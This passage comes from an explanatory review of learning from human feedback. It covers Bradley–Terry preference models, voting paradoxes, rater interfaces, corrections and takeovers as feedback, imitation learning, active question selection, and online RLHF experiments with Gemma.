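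Fatigue would also violate the independence assumption, because a tired rater is likely to make several errors in a row. Figures on its effect are hard to find. Of the 82 people whom Boerstler and colleagues recruited for the larger kidney study, only 29 gave all 600 answers. People evidently drop out of long questionnaires, but this does not show that those who stayed answered worse.

### One set of scores for everyone

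A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not how much the choice affects them. Suppose that 60% of users find a blunt medical answer slightly more convenient than a careful one, a gain of 1 point each, while the blunt answer leaves the other 40% worse off by 10 points each. If all of them pick the answer that suits them, the blunt one wins 60% of comparisons, and Bradley–Terry scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Yet its average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) examines this problem for any hidden influence on the answers and warns designers not to treat the learned scores as average utilities.

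Pooled comparisons may not show that people disagree. If half the raters rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if the raters tossed coins. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the types of annotator who made them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more replies.

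Disagreement between people can also produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, known since the eighteenth century. If three equal groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the fitted reward then depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. If it contains only A–B and B–C, Bradley–Terry ranks A first, with scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C. If it contains only B–C and C–A, the model ranks B first and A last for the same people.

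Some developers clean such labels before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that checks labels against answers that people have verified, then corrects or down-weights the ones that conflict. On subjective questions, this raised agreement from 76% with human annotation alone to 84%. Cleaning makes sense if a cycle comes from carelessness, but if it comes from three groups with different tastes, the correction favors one group's taste over the others'.

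### Condorcet and Borda winners

Without a single set of scores, "best" needs a definition. The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every rival more than half the time. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate against the others. In this example, they differ:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
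| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. If a company is deciding whether to replace B with A, most answers favour A. If users will see the chosen option next to a random alternative, they will prefer it more often if it is B. But B has the better average only because C is on the list. If the company drops C, A has the better average, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

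A Condorcet winner may not exist, as in the cycle of three groups. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) targets the Borda winner instead, because one always exists, even if preferences change arbitrarily over time. However, finding it can incur higher regret. Under Bradley–Terry, the option with the highest score is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, so the choice between them matters only when the model is wrong.

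### How the interface changes the data

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* compared six answering formats with 360 participants, who guided an algorithm towards a better news summary or photo edit. Some rated one result at a time, some compared two, and others rated or ranked several. Participants who rated single results went through more rounds. Those whose ranking format allowed ties declared them more often than those comparing two results. In the summary task, participants who could not declare ties when ranking chose "I don't know" more often than those who could. When learning from comparisons and rankings, the algorithm discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers, so the format determined how much of a person's opinion the model could use.

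In the photo task, the highest learned scores came from a format in which people ranked the results and showed how far apart they were. This is weak evidence that the format is better, because learned scores have no natural zero or unit and some formats used different optimisers. Standard measures of summary quality, such as word overlap with a human-written summary, hardly differed between formats.

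Designers can also use the interface to bring answers closer to the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), training people to judge by a chosen rule moved their answers towards the intended model, and so did changing the question in another experiment. These methods suit annotators who apply somebody else's standard, as in the InstructGPT project. But when the user's own preference defines success, teaching the user how to answer may change the preference that the designers wanted to learn.

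People who give advice also respond to what the system shows. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) studied classifiers that decide whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. Users could change which features a classifier relied on, such as the presence of particular words. In experiments with people and in simulations, these edits did not improve the classifier on average, and they could make it worse on new texts by fitting it too closely to the training examples. The study attributes this to local decisions. For instance, a user who sees the word "cheap" cause an error in one review may remove it without seeing the many reviews where it helped.

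### What simulated raters can show

Real raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often test a learner on simulated ones. In a typical test, a researcher picks the true scores, a program draws answers from the Bradley–Terry model, and the learner fits the same model to those answers. If the learner recovers the scores, the software works and the researcher knows how many answers it needs when the assumption holds. The test can't show whether people choose this way, because the researcher built the assumption into both the simulated rater and the learner. It also can't reveal a conflict like the one between A and B above, because the Condorcet and Borda winners are always the same under the Bradley–Terry model.

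Researchers can also program simulated raters to violate the model's assumption. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, simulates people who make mistakes, skip some comparisons or give extra weight to what they saw most recently. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, welcome this but object that the benchmark uses no human data. The benchmark can test whether a learner handles a given error, but finding out how often people make that error requires a study of real people.

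Language models that stand in for people avoid the circularity, because nobody programs them to follow Bradley–Terry. But they have their own inconsistencies. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, tested three models as judges and found cyclic verdicts in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A learner that copes with these errors may still fail with people, who may make different ones.

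Simulated raters are most useful as a baseline. In the kidney study, the simulated rater with a fixed rule showed how much disagreement came from having few answers. The researchers could not have learned this from real participants alone.

### Richer models of choice

One response is to model each user separately. Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of people should be personal, depend on context and change over time. *Pacos* (2023) adjusts a user's scores to the options on offer, and in a test on choices from real users it predicted when their preferences would reverse. But each person supplies little data. In the kidney study, a model of the same person from another session agreed only 7 percentage points more often than a model of somebody else. This probably understates the benefit of modelling users separately, because each single-session model learned from far fewer answers than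 the models of other people.

A learner that estimates a win rate for each pair instead of hidden scores can rely on weaker assumptions, several of which Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C, but the odds no longer have to multiply. The example in the table has a consistent order but fails even this condition, because B beats C 95% of the time and A beats C only 55%.

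A compromise gives each option a pair of numbers, (u, v), instead of a single score:

P(first wins) = logistic(u₁v₂ − u₂v₁)

If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the expression in brackets is 0.87 for A against B, B against C and C against A. The first option in each pair therefore wins 70% of the time, and the model reproduces a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a language-model version in which designers can add more numbers per reply to capture more complicated patterns.

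A learner can also keep a range of estimates instead of a single one, and act only on conclusions that hold throughout the range. Suppose it has the win rates against C from the table, but can only narrow A's win rate against B to between 45% and 65%. A's average is then between 50% and 60%, and B's is between 65% and 75%, so B is the Borda winner throughout the range, but the Condorcet winner is undecided. A range that allows for misspecification should not shrink with more answers the way an ordinary confidence interval does, because more answers to the same badly worded question do not make the wording better. It is hard to decide how wide the range should be.

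### Ranking well with a wrong model

The main defence of Bradley–Terry is that a wrong model can still put options in the right order. Tang and colleagues tested this with Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, which estimates Bradley–Terry scores by adjusting them after each game. They compared its predictions with those of a method that tracks a separate win rate for every pair. Lower loss means better predictions, and guessing gives 0.693:

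| Data | Results per competitor | Loss with Elo | Loss with separate win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone card decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

When each competitor has few results, the simpler Bradley–Terry model predicts better even though it is wrong, because it has far fewer parameters to estimate. In simulations, methods that predicted results well also tended to identify the stronger of two competitors correctly. These findings support using Bradley–Terry when each option appears in only a few comparisons.

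Tang and colleagues also prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, then with enough data the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average win rate. When fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair in the table of A, B and C, the model gives B a score of 1.33, A 0.89 and C 0. It correctly ranks the Borda winner, B, first, but it predicts that B will beat A 61% of the time, when A actually wins 55% of their comparisons. A developer who used these scores to find the Condorcet winner would pick the wrong option, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not help.

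The fitted order depends on how often each pair is compared. If people compare A with B more than four times as often as they compare either with C, the order reverses and A comes first. A learner that stops collecting comparisons with C because C appears weak could therefore reverse its ranking of A and B even though people's preferences have not changed.

Uneven pairing can cause errors even when the Condorcet and Borda winners agree. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players in a clear order of strength, where the second would beat the third 60% of the time. The third player meets only the fifth and wins 99% of those games, which puts their scores 4.60 apart. The second player would also beat the fifth 99% of the time, but the two never meet. They are compared only through the fourth player, who loses to the second 70% of the time and beats the fifth 51% of the time. The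 score gaps from these two pairings add up to only 0.89, which places the second player well below the third. Even an unlimited number of games with these pairings would not correct the mistake.

Pairing is uneven in real data too. Chatbot Arena paired strong models with each other more often than random pairing would have. A learner that chooses its own questions also pairs items unevenly, by design. Developers therefore have good reason to choose some pairs at random and use them to check whether the ranking holds.

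## Rankings, corrections and takeovers as feedback

Comparing two options takes little effort, but the comparison has only two possible answers. A person could instead rank ten options, take over the steering or explain what went wrong. These responses can give a learner more information, but they often take more time, skill or attention. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes this trade-off in robotics, where people often find it easier to choose between two movements than to demonstrate one, but a robot learning from such choices may need many more rounds of interaction.

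| Feedback | What the person does | What it reveals | Main cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Puts several items in order | Which item in every pair is better | Time, which grows with the list |
| Picking an exemplar | Chooses the item that best fits a description | One item that beats all the others shown | Reading the whole list |
| Approval or disapproval | Marks an action as good or bad | Whether the action met expectations | Watching the action |
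| Demonstration | Performs the task | A suitable action in each situation along the way | Skill with the task and the controls |
| Correction | Nudges the learner's behaviour | The direction of a better alternative | Attention and physical effort |
| Takeover | Takes control for a while | That the learner's plan looked unacceptable, and what to do instead | Constant watching and quick reactions |
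| Explanation | Describes the problem or the goal | Which features matter | Finding precise words |

### Treating any response as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret all these responses in the same way. The learner assumes that the person chose from a set of possible responses and tended to choose one that leads to better behaviour. Designers have to specify the set of responses and the behaviour that each response stands for. The probability of response c is then

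P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′))

where r(c) is the average hidden score of the behaviour that c stands for, the sum covers every response in the set, and β measures how reliably the person picks higher-scoring responses. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the set contains every way the person could have performed the task. After each response, the learner gives more weight to the hidden scores that made it likely.

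What a response means can depend on what else the person could have said. For example, a robot can obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. A learner that considers the other possible instructions can infer that the person probably wanted something else.

Designers rarely see all the alternatives a person could have chosen, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing them wrongly can make the learner's conclusions worse. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm 5 cm away from a vase. If they could have pushed it any distance, the learner should conclude that 5 cm is better than 10 cm, but if the arm would not move any further, the learner can conclude only that 5 cm is better than a shorter distance.

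Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise or punish a robot according to how it performs relative to their expectations. They therefore treat disapproval as a choice of the expected behaviour over the observed one. As expectations rise, a performance that once received praise may later receive disapproval. A learner that treats praise and disapproval as fixed scores would wrongly rate the later performance as worse.

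### Rankings save more questions than time

Under the same formula, a ranking is a series of choices in which the person picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three items have hidden scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that someone ranks them in that order is 7.39/11.11 × 2.72/3.72, or 49%.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, compared rankings with simpler questions for teaching a classifier whether words have positive or negative connotations. Simulated raters, based on existing human ratings of each word, supplied the answers. The researchers separately timed real crowd workers, 83 on picking a word and 63 on ranking, and fitted a formula for the time each question takes. Multiplying that time by the number of questions needed for 75% accuracy gives the total:

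| Question | Possible answers | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 8 | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 120 | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking four words reduces the number of questions by 85% but the time by only about 42%, and picking one of the four is slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues calculate that rankings of ten words yield the most information per second, and report that choosing questions this way cuts learning time by more than 57% compared with labels. However, their simulated raters judge each word as accurately in a list of ten as in a list of two. Real people may become careless with long lists, which would reduce the time saved.

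### When nobody intervenes

When a person supervising a robot does nothing, Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice to let the robot continue rather than switch it off. Switching it off means choosing the robot's movements so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing means choosing its full plan. Inaction is therefore evidence that the plan is better than stopping, provided the person was watching.

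The learner can infer less from a person's inaction when that person watches less often. Suppose the learner thinks its plan is equally likely to score 2 points more or 2 points less than stopping. With β = 1, an attentive person lets the good plan continue 88% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. If the person does nothing, the probability that the plan is good rises from 50% to 88%. If they watch only half the time, they let the good plan continue 94% of the time and the bad one 56%, so the probability rises only to 63%. If they watch a tenth of the time, it rises to 52%.

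An intervention lowers the probability to 12% in all three cases, because only someone who was watching could have intervened. Repeated inaction is harder to interpret. Ten seconds without an intervention are good evidence for the plan if attention lapses at random from one second to the next, but the person may instead have left the room.

Even an attentive person may not bother to intervene. In Bıyık's model, people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and intervene with probability

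Φ(expected improvement − effort of intervening)

where Φ is the normal-curve function from the probit model. If intervening would improve matters by 1 point and takes no effort, the person does so 84% of the time. If the effort costs 2 points, they do so only 16% of the time. Inaction therefore suggests that the robot's behaviour was tolerable, which is weaker than saying that the person would have done the same. People may also misjudge the robot and stop it just before it would have corrected itself.

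Bıyık counts inaction as approval only if the person is present and able to intervene, but the formula has no term for inattention. Designers who want to learn from inaction need separate evidence that the person is watching, such as answers to occasional prompts. Without that evidence, learning only from interventions is safer.

### Why copied demonstrations let errors compound

A demonstration shows the right action only in situations that the expert reached. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane never shows how to get back from the verge. A learner that copies this driver and drifts off course has no example to follow and will probably make further mistakes.

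Suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. On average, it spends about 4.9 steps off course in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. Doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the time off course, because the learner has twice as many chances to go wrong and each error lasts about twice as long.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general limit. Let T be the number of steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert visits. Then

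learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

In some tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of the length, so no tighter general limit is possible for plain copying.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the situations where the learner needs it:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches.
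3. The learner adds these answers to all its earlier data, retrains and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + u·T·ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations that came up during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.1% and u = 5, the term that depends on length is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200. For plain copying with the same ε, the figures are 10 and 40. In practice, ε may be higher for DAgger, because the learner must handle a wider range of situations.

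The limit grows linearly with T only if an expert could recover from the mistakes. If an expert could return the car to its lane within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is. But u can be as large as T if one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, and the limit is then quadratic again.

The proof also requires a bounded, strongly convex training loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum) that is never lower than the rate of disagreement with the expert. Neural networks generally do not meet the convexity condition. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to u·T, even with unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires the number of rounds to grow with u²T².

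The expert must also judge actions without being in control. This is easy for a planning program, but a person may struggle to give the right steering angle for a car somebody else is driving. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods both in a racing game with a human expert and in Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

### Learning from takeovers

Taking the wheel is more natural than labelling every moment of someone else's driving. But a good supervisor takes over before the car gets into danger, so the learner sees few examples of how to get out of it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predictions to make up for the missing examples.

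Their system shows the supervisor where the car would go over the next second if it kept repeating its current action. If the supervisor takes over, the system records their action as a demonstration. It also assumes they would prefer this action to the car's in each of the next few predicted situations. With four predicted situations, one corrective action provides five comparisons, including one for the present situation. The policy trains on the demonstrations and the comparisons, using a loss similar to that of direct preference optimisation but without a reference policy.

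A longer horizon makes the assumed preferences less reliable. Steering left may avoid a collision now but be the wrong action a second later, when it would send the car into a barrier. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learner can fall short of the supervisor. A longer horizon increases the part of this limit that comes from errors in the assumed preferences, but reduces the part that comes from the mismatch between the training situations and those the learner will meet.

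Five students with driving licences tested the method in a driving simulator. After 10,000 steps of training, which took 12 minutes, the car completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method. The students controlled the car for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% under the competing method. A policy trained only to copy 20,000 steps of human driving completed none of the test drives, although human drivers completed 95%.

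In a separate test with a simulated supervisor, removing the comparisons reduced the success rate from 81% to 42%, so they seem to account for much of the benefit. The method learns only from takeovers, so it does not count inattention as approval. But it assumes that the supervisor always knows and performs the right action, and five people are too few to show how well it works with poor drivers.

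### Combining corrections with words

A push on the steering wheel can be ambiguous. If a driver swerves away from a traffic cone, the car also leaves the middle of its lane, and a learner may conclude that the driver dislikes the middle of the lane. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use the driver's words to resolve this. Their learner scores behaviour as a weighted sum of features, such as distance from cones and position in the lane. A language model reads a remark such as "Stay away from the cones!" together with a description of the correction. It estimates which features the driver means, how much their weights should change and how confident it is. The learner then changes each weight by

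(σ²·ΔΦ + μ)/(Λσ² + 1)

where ΔΦ is the correction's effect on the feature, μ is the change suggested by the words, σ² is the uncertainty of that suggestion, and Λ is the learner's resistance to changing the weight. Λ is low for features that the driver means and high for the others.

Suppose that for distance from cones, ΔΦ is 0.5, μ is 2 and Λ is 1. With clear words (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by 1.86. With vague words (σ² = 10), it rises by 0.64, close to the 0.5 that the push alone would produce. If the push also changes the lane feature by 0.5, but the words do not concern that feature (μ = 0, Λ = 100, σ² = 10), the lane weight changes by only 0.005.

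With simulated users in a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, the combined method had an error of 0.08, compared with 0.59 for physical corrections alone. The method did nearly as well when the formula used words without the physical term, although the language model still received a description of the correction. A pilot study with 12 expert users of a robot arm found a similar pattern.

The results were different for 15 non-experts using a steering wheel in a simulator. The combined method had significantly lower error than either corrections or words alone. Participants preferred it to both, but did not find it significantly easier to use than corrections alone. They often gave indirect instructions such as "move to the right lane", which did not match the learner's features, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. The simulated users' instructions had been so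 clear that the simulations understated the value of physical corrections. The researchers had shown participants the driving style to teach, so the error measures how well they conveyed that style, not their own preferences.

### Letting people edit the learner's conclusions

People can also use words to correct what a learner has inferred about them. Someone who chooses a film may have wanted its humour, its action scenes or its historical setting, and the choice alone does not show which. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model suggests reasons for choices and condenses them into ten named qualities, such as emotional depth and action intensity. After each choice, the learner displays statements of what it has inferred about three of these qualities. The person confirms each statement, removes it or moves it along a five-level scale from "skip"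 to "love". The learner then fits its weights to the choices, with a penalty for departing from the edited statements.

In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, making 20 choices each. Limiting the learner to the ten named qualities improved its predictions of choices left out of training by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random combinations of features. Confirming or removing statements added 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films (−0.7). Moving statements along the scale added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The feedback helped most when the learner had been trained on only a few choices.

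People who confirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, even though this feedback had not improved the predictions. The two results come from slightly different versions of the model, because the summaries used settings fixed in advance and the accuracy figures used settings tuned afterwards. Still, a person's approval of a summary is weak evidence that it will predict their choices, since they may simply like the description rather than recognise themselves in it.

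## Which question to ask next

A learner nearly always has more possible questions than people have time to answer. Sixteen replies to one prompt form 120 pairs to compare, and a company may have hundreds of thousands of prompts. In active learning, the learner chooses which questions to ask, using an acquisition rule that estimates how much it would learn from each answer. The simplest alternative is to choose pairs at random, which takes almost no computing. In several recent experiments, active learning did no better than random choice.

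### Informative and merely unpredictable answers

Suppose a user prefers either short replies or detailed ones, and the learner gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. If it shows the user two replies of the same length that differ only in a few words, the user will pick each one half the time under either hypothesis. The learner can't predict the answer, but it also learns nothing from it, because each answer is equally likely under both hypotheses.

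The learner could instead show a short reply and a detailed one. A user who prefers short replies picks the short one 90% of the time, and a user who prefers detailed replies picks it 10% of the time. The learner still predicts a 50% chance that the user will pick the short reply. But if the user does pick it, the probability that they prefer short replies rises from 50% to 90%.

Mutual information measures how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty:

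information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Both averages run over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. H measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H(p) equals 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. For the two replies of equal length, the information is 1 − 1 = 0. For the short and detailed replies, H(0.9) and H(0.1) are both 0.47, so the information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, where a full bit would settle which hypothesis is true.

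*Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a robotics paper, interprets the two terms as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer and the person's own uncertainty when answering. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently.

A simpler rule picks the pair with the largest variance in predicted choice, which means the pair on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. The two rules usually favour similar questions, but not always:

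| Pair | Prediction if the user likes short replies | Prediction if the user likes detailed replies | Variance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Short and detailed | 90% | 10% | 0.160 | 0.53 bits |
| Pair C | 90% | 50% | 0.040 | 0.15 bits |
| Pair D | 99% | 60% | 0.038 | 0.21 bits |

The variance rule picks C over D, although D offers more information. If the user makes the less likely choice in pair D, they almost certainly like detailed replies, because that choice has a probability of 40% under one hypothesis and 1% under the other. When the predictions differ only slightly, the information is roughly the variance divided by 1.39·p·(1 − p), where p is the average prediction. The variance rule leaves out this division and so undervalues questions with a likely answer.

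Both rules need several competing predictions for the same pair, and an ordinary reward model supplies only one. If it predicts 50%, the two replies may be equally good, or the training data may have contained nothing like them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical remedies. Developers can train an ensemble, a group of reward models whose predictions tend to agree where there are many comparisons and differ elsewhere. Or they can keep a single network and fit a probability distribution over the weights in its last layer, instead of one set of values. An ensemble can still miss errors that its members share. If every member scores long replies too highly, their predictions agree, so neither rule prioritizes questions about length.

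### When the most informative question is a poor choice

Mutual information accounts for how hard a question is to answer, but only through the learner's model of people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap in scores always makes a choice easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle to choose between two options that are too different to compare. In their model, each user has an ideal, such as a favourite shade of blue, and judges options by their squared distance from it. The error in each judgement grows in proportion to that squared distance.

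Suppose the user's ideal lies 1 unit from the learner's best guess, and the user's errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is half the squared distance from each shade to the ideal. If the learner offers two shades, 1 unit on either side of its guess, the user picks the one nearer the ideal 98% of the time. With shades 0.1 units on either side, this falls to 71% because the shades look alike. It is also 71% with shades 10 units on either side, because both are so far from the ideal. If the size of the errors were constant, the user would pick the nearer shade more reliably as the shades moved apart.

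Nadagouda and colleagues use this model to construct a pair of options to ask about, instead of scoring every pair on a list. Their method centres the pair on the best guess, so that both answers are equally likely, and separates the options by a moderate distance in the direction where the guess is most uncertain. If the options have to come from a fixed collection, replacing each one with its nearest match can make the pair less informative. The method therefore searches for whole pairs that resemble the ideal pair and calculates the information only for those. How much this helps depends on whether people find distant options as hard to compare as the model assumes.

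Designers can also make a question easier by explaining its purpose. In the study design of *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), some participants get an explanation before their questions of what the robot has yet to learn, such as how far to stay from a laptop. Such explanations suit people who are conveying a standard they already know, but when the standard is their own preference, an explanation may change that preference.

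An answer can also be informative about a person but irrelevant to the decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses clinicians' comparisons to learn how they weigh the different effects of a treatment. Its acquisition rule scores questions by how much information they provide about the overall benefit to the patients concerned, rather than about the weights themselves. For example, if no available treatment affects sleep, a question about sleep doesn't help, however uncertain the weight clinicians give it.

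For a reward model, the relevant decision may be which reply wins each pair. Suppose the learner estimates the gap in scores at 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule that targets the largest uncertainty would select the first pair, even though the same reply wins across the whole range from 1 to 5. The second gap could lie anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, so that pair's winner is still unknown. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore compare each uncertainty with the size of the gap. The ratios here are 0.67 and 2.5, which favours asking about the second pair. They report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on stored preference datasets and synthetic data.

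Their goal is to identify every winner correctly, but developers do not always need this, since picking the wrong reply in a near-tie does the user little harm. RLHF may also require an estimate of the size of large gaps, as the discussion of near-certain answers showed.

Questions also differ in how long they take to answer. A pair that offers 0.53 bits but takes a minute to read provides less information per minute than one that offers 0.15 bits in ten seconds. Answering takes even longer if a person has to try each option physically. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which addresses robots that assist people's movement, Park and Collins (2026) assume about two minutes of use per question, so 200 questions would take more than six and a half hours. Each question compares a new setting with one the person has already tried, so it needs only one trial.

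Park and Collins's learner must also learn how each setting affects the person's body so that it can choose settings that produce an informative comparison. Their acquisition rule looks one step ahead by predicting the possible results of a trial and calculating how much each would reduce the remaining uncertainty about settings that might be as good as the current one. With 30 simulated users, the learner needed fewer trials to learn preferences using this rule than using plain mutual information.

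### Feedback stored before training and feedback gathered during it

In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before they train the policy. In online RLHF, they keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's replies during training. In periodic RLHF, which lies between the two, they collect a large round of comparisons, retrain the policy, and use the new policy's replies for the next round.

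Stored comparisons go out of date as the model improves. If the original model answers tax questions badly, the stored comparisons are mostly between bad answers. Once training has removed the worst mistakes, developers need to know which of two decent answers is better, but the stored data may contain few such pairs. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the quality and coverage of the dataset as the main constraint on offline training.

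Gathering feedback online does not guarantee varied replies. Li, Oh and Li (2025) point out in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that standard online methods rely on the policy's own randomness to produce new kinds of reply. If the policy gives an excellent reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of sixteen replies to a prompt will include one about 0.16% of the time. The rest of the time, no rule for choosing pairs can select an excellent reply, because the policy has not produced one.

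Some methods therefore add an exploration bonus that makes unusual replies more likely, although Li and colleagues prove that several earlier bonuses fail to do this. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the bonus depends on which differences between replies the past comparisons have covered. If 99 comparisons involved replies that differed only in length, by one unit, the uncertainty about the effect of length falls to a tenth of its starting value. The uncertainty about tone, which no comparison has tested, does not change. The bonus is then ten times as large for a pair that differs in tone as for a pair that differs in length.

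### Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

The largest reported gain from choosing questions during training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, the company's family of smaller language models. They used 200,000 prompts for training and set aside 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The training prompts covered subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and science.

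The rater was simulated. It was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had learned from real human feedback. For each pair, it scored both replies, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model and drew a choice at random. The researchers compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Which model writes the replies | When the models learn | Which two replies the rater sees |
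|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | After all the comparisons | A random pair |
| Periodic | The policy from the last round | After every 25,600 comparisons, starting afresh | A random pair |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 comparisons | A random pair from sixteen |
| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 comparisons | The pair from sixteen with the largest variance |

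The policy's training signal is the reward model's predicted probability that one reply beats another, minus one half. If the reward model gives reply A a 60% chance of beating reply B, the signal is +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. Earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed.

Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a nudge of 0.02, for illustration, the signals would be +0.12 and −0.08, so on balance training would encourage the replies it samples. They also tried returning to a policy from before the collapse, lowering the learning rate, and training without a reward model, an approach similar to direct preference optimisation (DPO). All three gave worse results than the nudge.

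The information-directed procedure adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. The small networks share the reward model's main network, so they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member of the ensemble combines a fixed random network with one that learns from the comparisons. The fixed parts make the members' predictions differ at the start, and training brings the predictions together where there is enough data. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen replies, which form 120 pairs. The learner calculates each member's prediction for every pair and sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

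In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Among the sixteen replies, the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a rater who chooses between them shows which reading of the comment they prefer. A pair picked at random could easily have been near-duplicates too.

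The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the trained model's reply to the original model's. Better questions account for only part of this tenfold reduction. The online procedures also learn from fresh replies, use the nudge, and train the policy on the replies with the highest and lowest predicted scores, whereas the offline procedure trains it on random pairs.

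Comparing the online and information-directed procedures is a better test of the choice of questions, because the two update the policy in similar ways. The information-directed version also has a larger output network, but the researchers found that a larger network did not help the other procedures. They credit both online learning and the choice of questions with large gains.

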